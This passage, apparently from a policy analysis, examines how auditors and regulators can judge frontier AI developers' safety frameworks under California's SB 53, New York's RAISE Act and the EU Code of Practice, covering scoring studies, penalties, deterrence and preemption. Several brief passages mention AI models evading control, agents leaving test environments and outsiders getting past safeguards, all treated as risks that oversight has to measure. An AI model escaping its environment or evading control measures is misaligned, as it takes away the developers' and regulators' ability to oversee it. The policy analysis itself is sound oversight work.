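The topic on standards is the closest SB 53 comes to an outside benchmark. Suppose Larkfield writes in its framework that it follows a published security standard under which two people must approve every export of model weights. An auditor can test Larkfield against the two-person rule even if the framework never mentions that rule. But Larkfield chose the standard, and could have chosen an easier one or none. The topic therefore gives the auditor more promises to check, but doesn't help the auditor decide whether they are sufficient.

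Signatories to the Code must take "appropriate" measures, and their frameworks must be "state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary, which Zacherl reproduces, defines both terms, as well as "best practice".

| Term | Meaning in the Code | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | The methods that developers of these models accept as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time | The developers' shared opinion |
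| State of the art | The forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice | The most advanced work, including work by outside researchers |
| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative | The risk itself |

The definition of best practice becomes circular when an examiner uses it to judge the whole industry. If every company covered by the safety chapter tested for biological risk with multiple-choice exams and considered those exams the best method, they would be best practice, however poorly they measured how much a model can help a novice. The standard would also fall if the companies relaxed their testing one after another, even without coordinating.

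The other two definitions avoid this problem. A method that every developer accepts is still not "appropriate" if it does not suit the risk. In the first recital, signatories also recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If a small model failed Larkfield's exam badly, the exam might be enough to rule out serious help with a weapon. A score of 84 per cent does not rule out such help, so Larkfield would need a better method. The Code gives the example of human uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

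"State of the art" is also hard to apply, because two research groups may publish different methods and no official body decides which is the most advanced. Measure 10.1 helps an examiner somewhat by requiring a signatory to keep track of why it relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer alternative, and to give the AI Office those reasons on request. An examiner with access to those reasons could check whether Larkfield considered uplift studies and why it rejected them.

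The best available method may also be inadequate. If nobody knows how to stop a very capable model from evading control, a developer can use the most advanced safeguards and still face an unacceptable risk. The Code therefore requires signatories to justify that the risks are acceptable before they proceed, in addition to meeting the state-of-the-art requirement.

The Code is most useful to an examiner where it describes the adversary. Signatories must set a security goal that covers, among others, "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. An examiner could hire a team of that size to try to steal the weights. A successful theft would show that the protection was inadequate, although a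 failed attempt would be weaker evidence that it was adequate. Signatories must also be at least as skilled at drawing out a model's capabilities as the people they expect to misuse it. The Code gives no comparable specification for state-backed attackers.

### What New York required and then dropped

New York came closest to giving examiners a general legal standard. In the version that the legislature passed in 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, imposed three duties that depended on reasonableness or appropriateness:

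- A large developer's safety protocol had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer had to put in place appropriate safeguards to prevent an unreasonable risk of that harm.
- It could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk.

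The second and third duties applied regardless of what the developer had written. Brackwater could have followed its entire ten-sentence framework and still broken the law by releasing a dangerous model with only a warning. The California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 described the New York bill as requiring audits, but the text that passed does not require them. The Attorney General would have had to prove Brackwater's breach.

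Courts already judge reasonableness in negligence cases. One common method in the United States compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose filters would cost Larkfield $5 million and halve the chance of an incident that would do $2 billion of damage. If the chance without filters is 1 per cent, the filters reduce it by 0.5 percentage points and prevent an expected loss of 0.005 × $2 billion, or $10 million, so leaving them out looks unreasonable. If the chance is 0.2 per cent, they prevent an expected loss of only $2 million, and Larkfield has a defence. The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, so each side would bring experts with different estimates.

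Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The objection has some force, since a developer could not have known before a launch which estimate a court would accept. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with a text modelled on SB 53, instead of specifying how much protection was reasonable. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

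| Subject | As passed in 2025 | Taking effect in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the document | Reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | A detailed description of how the developer handles ten topics |
| Safeguards | Appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | A description of how the developer applies mitigations |
| Deployment | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk | A description of how the developer reviews risks and mitigations before deciding |
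| Security | Reasonable protections, including against sophisticated attackers | A description of practices for securing unreleased weights |
| Annual review | Must account for new capabilities and industry best practices | Update "as appropriate" |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Summaries in a transparency report |

The new provisions on frameworks and transparency reports omit all three duties. The word "reasonable" still appears in narrower provisions, such as the protection for statements a developer made in good faith and the rule that the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts once the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that one occurred. As in California, "due care" appears in the legislature's findings, which impose no duty. The new text also adopts SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends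 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains.

New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's on one point. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas SB 53 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A New York examiner could therefore insist that Brackwater explain what its engineer looks for during the afternoon of testing. Brackwater could comply by adding a page of explanation, without doing any more testing.

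New York may also find it easier than California to add requirements later. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's financial regulator. California's agencies have no power to define a good answer to the ten topics. Rules on what counts as a detailed description would fit the New York act well, but a rule setting a minimum level of protection would be easier to challenge, because the framework provision requires developers to describe what they do.

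### Scoring frameworks against other industries

Without a legal minimum, an examiner can compare a framework with good practice elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It uses 65 criteria from a model of risk management that draws on aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

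The researchers scored each criterion from 0 per cent, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100 per cent, if it met the highest possible standard. A bare acknowledgement earned 10 per cent, and a moderately detailed answer with important gaps earned 50 per cent. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others reviewed all the scores. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four parts that counted equally, so Anthropic's overall score was (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4, or about 34 per cent.

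| Part of the framework | Median | Highest company score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8 per cent. The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring answer any company gave to each criterion. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered the most advanced. G42, an Emirati company, committed to annual external audits of its compliance, and Naver, a South Korean one, promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Stelling and colleagues suggest that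 the leaders could learn from such companies, but also that a company with weaker models may find ambitious promises easy to make because it faces less pressure to act on them.

These results give a rough measure of the circularity in the Code's definition of best practice. If best practice meant the best that any single developer had written down, a framework that fully met it would still score only 54 per cent against the standards of other dangerous industries. If it meant what most developers accept, the score would be closer to the median of 18 per cent.

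The gaps also have different causes. Banks and nuclear operators have long had internal auditors and risk committees, so an examiner can fairly criticise the seven of the twelve AI companies that scored zero on internal audit. An examiner has less reason to fault a developer for not stating what probability of a catastrophe of a given size it would tolerate, since none of the twelve had done so and the methods may not exist yet. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to bypass them succeed. The median score for measures to show that a model would not escape control was 6 per cent.

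#### How far the scores measure adequacy

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. The study is closer to a demanding content check than to a full adequacy check. Larkfield would get credit for naming an exam, a passing score and a committee, even though the exam measures the wrong thing.

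The scores also depend on judgement. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch measured something different, since it also counted evidence from outside the frameworks. But even within Stelling and colleagues' study, the order of the top two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, depends on the weighting. Without governance, OpenAI averages about 33 per cent over the other three parts and Anthropic about 29.

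Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, also led the work that produced the risk management model underlying the benchmark. SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclosed that involvement and published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42.

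A company may not do what it has promised in writing. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Other companies may take precautions that they don't describe. Stelling and colleagues still count missing descriptions as a weakness, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a precaution they don't know about.

Another limitation for an auditor in California is that the researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rather than its Frontier Compliance Framework, which they considered less comprehensive. The 34 per cent score therefore applies to the voluntary policy, and the framework that Anthropic must follow under SB 53 might have scored lower. Stelling and colleagues revised the study after version 3.0 of the policy came out in February 2026 but did not change the score. Version 3.0 would probably lose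 marks on the criterion about halting development, where Anthropic had shared the top score of 50 per cent, and might gain some for its regular Risk Reports. No later scoring on the same criteria is known.

### Who writes the criteria in financial reporting

In the United States, managers of listed companies must assess each year whether their internal controls are good enough to prevent serious errors in the accounts. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2003 require them to use a suitable, recognised framework rather than criteria of their own. The framework must come from a body that followed due process, which includes circulating it widely for public comment.

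Most companies use *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting, auditing and finance associations. A company still designs its own controls, such as requiring two signatures on any payment above $10,000. COSO's framework supplies the criteria for judging whether those controls, taken together, are effective.

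An auditor can therefore fault a company that followed its own rules. Suppose staff always obtained the two signatures, but the same two people also kept the accounts and could hide a false payment. If that created a reasonable possibility that a material error would go unnoticed, the company would have a "material weakness", and its managers could not report that the controls were effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on the controls, using the same framework as the managers. Larkfield's weak exam has the same kind of flaw as the two signatures, but an auditor limited to checking adherence cannot make an equivalent finding.

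The Commission's other tests for a suitable control framework closely match the characteristics that ISAE 3000 requires of audit criteria. A frontier developer's own framework might pass some of these tests, but it would fail the requirement for an outside author and public comment.

AI developers could not simply borrow this system. COSO's criteria work partly because accountants have a fairly settled idea of what makes an error material, and because later corrections to the accounts often expose controls that failed. AI has no agreed equivalent for catastrophic risk. Due process is also slow. COSO published its framework in 1992 and did not fully update it until 2013, while Anthropic revised its safety policy five times in the first seven months of 2026.

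An outside body could start with the parts that change least. Governance is the obvious candidate, because other industries have long experience with it and AI companies could already reach 75 per cent by copying one another. A rule that whoever tests a model must not also certify compliance would apply to Brackwater's engineer today and would probably still make sense in ten years. Criteria for testing biological capabilities would need revising much more often.

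### What happened when other laws required plans

Better criteria matter only if frameworks change what companies do, and there is little evidence on whether they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, treats their effectiveness in practice as uncertain. The best available substitute for direct evidence is research on older laws that, like SB 53, required companies to write their own plans.

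Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator worried about food poisoning could require a factory to install certain equipment, limit the bacteria in the finished food, or make the factory identify where contamination might occur and write a plan to prevent it. Coglianese and Lazer call the third option management-based regulation. They argue that it suits industries where companies differ too much for one technical rule and where the government cannot easily measure the result it wants.

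Frontier AI fits that description well. A safeguard for a chatbot may not suit an agent that runs its own code, and no instrument measures the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. But the difficulty of measuring results also makes a bad plan hard to detect. Coglianese and Lazer therefore stress that a company's interests may differ from the public's, and that the government may have to oversee both the planning and what follows from it.

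Lori Bennear tested the approach in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen American states had passed laws requiring manufacturing plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce pollution. The plants typically did not have to carry out the plans. Bennear compared changes in pollution at plants subject to these laws with changes at plants that were not, using data on about 31,000 plants.

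Comparing changes matters because pollution might have fallen anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that average releases fell from 100 tonnes to 60 in states with a planning law and from 100 to 85 elsewhere. Of the 40-tonne fall, 15 tonnes would probably have happened without the law, so its effect would be the remaining 25 tonnes, or about 29 per cent of the 85 that would otherwise have been released.

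Bennear's actual estimate was close to that. Plants subject to planning laws released roughly 30 per cent less than she would have expected without the laws, and they were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. The effect lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded. It may have faded because plants made the cheap improvements first, because managers started to treat the plan as paperwork, or because plants in other states caught up.

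The study relied on plants' own reports of their releases, which covered only chemicals they used above certain amounts, so a plant that reduced its use to just below the limit could appear to have eliminated its pollution. States that pass planning laws may also differ from other states in ways the comparison did not capture. Even so, the study is fairly strong evidence that writing a plan can change a company's behaviour without a rule on what the plan must achieve.

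### What carries over to rare catastrophes

The reason planning worked for pollution probably applies to some work at AI companies. A plant manager who has to trace every chemical may find a leak that is cheap to fix. Similarly, a developer that has to describe how it protects model weights may discover that 400 employees have access and only 30 need it. SB 53 should have an advantage over the pollution laws because it requires developers to implement and comply with their frameworks, whereas those laws typically did not require companies to carry out their plans.

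The fading effect suggests that the annual review may not be enough to sustain a framework's benefits. SB 53 required developers to have their first frameworks in January 2026. If the benefits followed the same pattern, which is only a guess, much of them would be gone by about 2032 unless somebody kept pressing for improvement. An annual review that changes nothing would not create that pressure, but the Code's requirement that a framework stay at least state of the art might, if the AI Office enforces it.

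The incentives carry over less well to AI developers. A factory that wastes fewer chemicals usually saves money. A developer likewise gains from protecting its weights, which are among its most valuable assets, but delaying a profitable model costs it a great deal and mostly protects other people. Planning laws should therefore improve security more than they encourage developers to hold models back. The scores from Stelling and colleagues fit this expectation. The best practices combined scored 74 per cent on security measures but only 40 per cent on safeguards against misuse. However, the scores also fit the researchers' own explanation that security teams can borrow established methods from ordinary cybersecurity.

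An average can also hide inaction by the developer that creates the most risk. With pollution, a 30 per cent cut at most plants is a real gain even if a few plants do nothing. But suppose nine AI developers each create 1 unit of risk and a tenth creates 20. If the nine cut their risk by 30 per cent and the tenth does nothing, the average cut per developer is 27 per cent, while total risk falls by only about 9 per cent, from 29 units to 26.3.

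Nobody could repeat Bennear's study for catastrophes, because it relied on thousands of plants that released measurable amounts of chemicals every year. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of ten years without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If frameworks halved the risk, that chance would rise to 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore almost as likely if frameworks do nothing as if they halve the risk.

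Researchers would instead have to study things they can observe more often, such as how often outside testers get past a developer's safeguards, how many employees can reach the weights, and how long the developer takes to notice that an agent has left its test environment. Near misses are especially valuable, and the Code already treats them as possible grounds for reassessing a framework. A company could improve on all of these measures and still miss an unfamiliar danger. But if outside testers got past Larkfield's filters in 40 of 100 attempts one year and 38 the next, an examiner would have good reason to doubt that the framework was improving the filters.

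## What enforcement adds

An examiner who doubts that Larkfield's filters are improving can say so in a report, but only a public authority can penalise the company or force it to change. California's Attorney General can penalise Larkfield for breaking its own promises. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act rather than Larkfield's promises, and can impose much larger fines.

### What California can punish

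Section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), makes a large frontier developer liable for four kinds of failure:

- failing to publish, or send to the state, a "compliant document" that SB 53 requires, such as a framework or a summary of internal-use risk;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework;
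- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that private parties cannot sue over these violations, although employees can sue over retaliation.

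The first item on the list covers failures that a content check would find, because a framework that omits one of the ten topics does not comply. The last item covers failures that an adherence check would find. No item covers a framework that is complete and followed but too weak for the risk.

The list also omits some of the act's other duties. For example, section 22757.15 sets no penalty for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident, as the act requires, or for a large developer that skips its annual review. But a developer can make itself liable for neglecting such a duty by repeating it in its framework. Brackwater could face a penalty for skipping the review because it promises in its framework to reread the document every January.

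#### The good-faith exception

SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the subdivision on misleading statements, and the duty to comply with the framework is in a different subdivision. An analysis from the California Legislature supports this reading, since it describes the exception as limiting "the prohibition on false or misleading statements" and does not mention compliance.

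Suppose Larkfield's release software wrongly shows that a model has taken the biology exam. The company believes the software, releases the model, and claims in its transparency report that it followed its framework. Larkfield has a defence for the false statement if it was reasonable to rely on the software. It has no such defence for releasing the model without the exam, though a court might consider an honest mistake less severe. An auditor can therefore report the missed exam without establishing what Larkfield's managers believed.

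#### What counts as one violation

The legislature did not define "violation", which can matter more than the $1 million cap. If Larkfield promises to encrypt its unreleased weights but leaves those of three models unencrypted for 90 days, the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts:

| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One for the broken promise | 1 | $1 million |
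| One for each model | 3 | $3 million |
| One for each model on each day | 270 | $270 million |

Larkfield could argue that the legislature would have written "per day" if it had wanted daily penalties. The Attorney General could reply that each model created a separate danger. Counting by model is most natural for a promise about releases, because each release is a separate decision. It is less obvious how to count a failure that continues for months.

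California courts have sometimes accepted very high counts of violations under older consumer laws. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. That case does not decide how to count violations under SB 53. But it shows why an auditor should report how many times a developer broke each commitment, on which dates and for which models, since "one exception" could describe any row in the table.

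### How the Attorney General gets evidence

The Attorney General relies on general law to inspect a developer's records, because SB 53 grants no special power to do so. Sections 11180 and following of California's Government Code let the heads of state departments investigate matters within their jurisdiction, demand documents and question witnesses before filing a lawsuit. If a company refuses, the Attorney General can ask a court to order it to comply.

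California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September 2026, after opening a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. According to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and the office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law.

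Less than seven weeks later, the Attorney General of California sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company responded to the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

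No court has decided whether OpenAI's response was adequate. If the allegation is true, a subpoena did not quickly give the state the test logs and approvals it would need to check adherence. An auditor whose contract guarantees access could ask for those records on the first day.

#### Why the lawsuit relies on other laws

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance claims in its lawsuit against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times as high, but a penalty is the only remedy section 22757.15 provides. In the lawsuit, the state is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could affect OpenAI much more than a few million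 dollars in penalties.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state could bring these claims without treating the Hugging Face breach as a critical safety incident. If one of the internal policies was OpenAI's SB 53 framework at the time, the same conduct could also lead to a penalty under SB 53, because the act leaves remedies under other laws intact.

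As of early December 2026, there is no known action for an SB 53 penalty, including over the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Other authorities are also investigating. Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the Federal Trade Commission is conducting an industry-wide inquiry and that attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, have asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack.

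### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, working through the AI Office. Its main powers are in four articles:

- **Article 91:** It can demand documents and information from a developer.
- **Article 92:** It can evaluate a model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
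- **Article 93:** It can ask a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
- **Article 101:** It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The same maximum fine applies to a developer that supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model or fails to take a measure the Commission requested under Article 93. Larkfield would therefore risk a large fine if it withheld its test logs, even if they showed it had done nothing wrong. SB 53 has no comparable penalty for withholding records.

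The Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and give it a chance to respond before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

#### When breaking the Code also breaks the Act

The Commission cannot fine a developer under Article 101 just for breaking a commitment in the Code, because it has to show that the developer infringed the AI Act. Suppose Larkfield is a signatory whose framework requires both a practical study of biological risk and a review by a panel of outside scientists before release. If Larkfield skips the review, it breaks its commitment to implement its framework, but it might still satisfy Article 55 if the practical study thoroughly evaluated the same danger.

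If a developer skips both tests and has no other evidence about biological risk, it has probably broken Article 55 as well, because it has not evaluated the model for that risk. A signatory that departs from the Code will also find it harder to use the Code to show compliance.

The Code can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the Code. An auditor who finds a breach should therefore record whether the developer served the purpose of the missing step in another way.

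#### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has led to no known fine or order to restrict a model. The investigation could show how much of a developer's internal record the Commission is willing to demand, and whether it treats a company's framework as evidence of what the company should have done.

### Whether the penalties can deter

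The maximum penalty per violation is the same for every large frontier developer in California, while in the EU it rises with turnover. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover, because above that level 3 per cent of turnover is more than €15 million.

| Annual turnover, in dollars or euros | California's maximum per violation | Share of turnover | EU maximum | Share of turnover |
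|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | No penalty under SB 53 | – | €15 million | 7.5% |
| 500 million | No penalty under SB 53 | – | €15 million | 3% |
| 2 billion | $1 million | 0.05% | €60 million | 3% |
| 20 billion | $1 million | 0.005% | €600 million | 3% |

A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and an amount equal to the EU's maximum fine about every 11 days.

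Deterrence also depends on the chance that the developer will have to pay. A simple formula is:

expected cost = p × (F + L)

Here, p is the probability that an authority discovers and proves the breach, F is the total penalty, and L is the other losses that would follow, such as lost customers. Suppose Larkfield's turnover is 20 billion and delaying a launch to wait for the biology exam would cost 20 million. On purely financial grounds, it has a reason to wait only if the expected cost of skipping the exam exceeds 20 million.

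| Situation | Penalty (F) | Other losses (L) | Probability at which waiting becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | 1 million | 0 | Never |
| California, with a loss of 1% of turnover | 1 million | 200 million | About 10% |
| EU, maximum fine | 600 million | 0 | About 3% |
| EU, one-tenth of the maximum | 60 million | 0 | About 33% |

California's penalty would not deter Larkfield on its own, even if the company were certain to be caught. If being caught also cost Larkfield 1 per cent of its turnover, waiting would be worthwhile, but almost all the deterrence would come from the lost business. However, if the Attorney General could prove 100 violations and get the maximum penalty for each, Larkfield would have a reason to wait once the chance of being caught passed 20 per cent.

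The EU's larger fines may not be enough to deter breaches either. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, and no one knows how much it will fine a developer for a missed test. If it typically imposes a tenth of the maximum, deterrence will depend heavily on its ability to find breaches.

Independent audits could raise the probability of detecting and proving a breach in any jurisdiction. In September 2025, California's legislators cut their bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed its annual audit requirement. Suppose an audit would have raised that probability from 20 to 40 per cent. The expected penalty for one violation would then have been up to $4 million under the July version of the bill, compared with up to $200,000 under the enacted law.

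The formula assumes that Larkfield's managers care only about money. Many managers would also want to avoid a disaster, and staff might refuse to release an untested model, but the law matters most when those motives aren't enough.

### The incentive to promise less

A developer that can incur a penalty for breaking its own promises has a reason to write promises that are hard to break. Suppose Larkfield's lawyers are choosing between three versions of a clause on biological testing:

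1. "We complete a practical study with at least 60 novices no later than 14 days before each release."
2. "We test for biological risk where appropriate."
3. "One engineer spends an afternoon looking for signs of biological risk before each release."

In each case, Larkfield runs the same 60-person study and finishes it ten days before release. Under the first version, it has broken its framework and could face a penalty. Under the second, no auditor could show a breach. Under the third, it has complied as long as the engineer did an afternoon's work. Larkfield therefore faces the greatest legal risk under the version that gives the public the most useful promise.

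SB 53 discourages vague promises to some extent, because a framework has to describe how the developer approaches each topic. But a developer can meet this requirement with modest promises, so the law does less to discourage those.

#### What pushes in the other direction

The penalty for a minor breach can be small because Section 22757.15 ties the amount to severity. The Attorney General could seek a token sum from a developer that finished a demanding study four days late and a much larger one from a developer that never tested its model. If the Attorney General published a policy to that effect, developers would have less reason to fear making precise promises.

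Customers can also demand more than the statute does. For example, a bank that buys access to Larkfield's models could make the 60-person study a condition of its contract. If Larkfield then weakened the promise to avoid a penalty, it would risk losing the bank. This works only if customers can tell a good test from a weak one and the danger affects them. A bank has a clear reason to care about cyberattacks but may pay less attention to a test for biological weapons.

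Publication adds some pressure, because a developer that promised only an afternoon of testing would probably score badly in a comparison like Stelling and colleagues'. But the financial consequences of a low score are uncertain, and a company whose models are cheaper or more capable than its rivals' may not worry about one.

The EU's approach does more to remove the incentive to promise little. A signatory has to justify its limits to the AI Office, and Article 55 applies whatever the company promised. If Larkfield promised only an afternoon of testing, it could keep to its framework, but the Commission could still fine it for failing to evaluate the model properly.

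Moving an ambitious promise from the legally required framework to a voluntary policy also gives only limited legal protection. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers voluntary policies, so if Larkfield publishes one it does not intend to follow, the Attorney General could argue that the policy misleads the public. The lawsuit against OpenAI relies on a similar theory under the Unfair Competition Law. A company that meant to keep the promise and later changed its mind would have a better defence.

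#### What the framework texts show

OpenAI's documents allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Four differences between its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and its SB 53 framework of May 2026 bear on the incentive:

| Change in the SB 53 framework | Does it fit the prediction that liability weakens promises? |
|---|---|
| "Appropriate" mitigations replace specific safeguards for high cyber capability | Yes |
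| The promise to halt development at the Critical level is absent | Yes |
| The exception for a rival's dangerous model is absent | No |
| Harmful manipulation is included | No, though the EU Code requires signatories to address it |

The first change removed the clause at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. This is consistent with an incentive to remove promises that have created legal problems, although OpenAI may have had other reasons.

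The gap between Anthropic's compliance document and its voluntary policy is weaker evidence. The voluntary policy was already more detailed because Anthropic had revised it for two years, and it serves purposes that SB 53 does not cover.

Two companies are too few to show that the law caused either change. Competition was increasing, and both companies had begun revising their voluntary policies before SB 53 took effect. A better study would count the testable promises in every developer's last framework before January 2026 and in its first legally required one. It would then compare the change with any change at developers the law doesn't cover, such as those below the revenue threshold, but no such study is known.

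### The threat of federal preemption

California can enforce SB 53 only while federal law allows it. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told federal agencies to consider national disclosure standards that could override those laws.

An executive order does not by itself cancel a state statute. Congress can override state law through legislation, an agency may be able to do so if Congress has given it that power, and a court can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

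As of early December 2026, no federal statute or court ruling is known to displace SB 53. In an October release, the Attorney General said he had opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. In September, he and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the largest AI models and their developers. A federal law could meet that request while leaving state rules in place, or it could replace them with weaker ones.

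Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts California's new laws with the federal preference for self-regulation behind September's White House accord. California has continued to propose rules. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that Governor Newsom's 18 November recommendations were meant to close a "gap" in federal oversight.

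Developers can also challenge disclosure laws on constitutional grounds. xAI sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law took its trade secrets and forced it to speak. In a commentary on the case, Sokhansanj suggests that developers could use similar arguments against other AI transparency laws.

xAI lost the first round. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that in March a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The argument about trade secrets looks weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact them. The argument about forced speech is harder to assess, because a framework contains judgements about future dangers as well as facts about a product.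 The March order did not decide that question for SB 53.

If federal law displaced SB 53, a developer could again treat its framework as voluntary, unless another law required it to follow one. The Attorney General could no longer seek SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework, but might still be able to sue over misleading claims under general consumer law. A developer that had signed the EU Code would still have to give the AI Office a framework and an explanation of its limits.

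SB 53 already has a more limited federal exception. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. If a defence contract barred Larkfield from disclosing anything about a model it had built for the military, the contract could override the duty to publish a transparency report on that model. It would not necessarily excuse Larkfield from testing the model as its framework requires. An auditor should therefore ask to see any contract terms the developer relies on and check which duties they conflict with.
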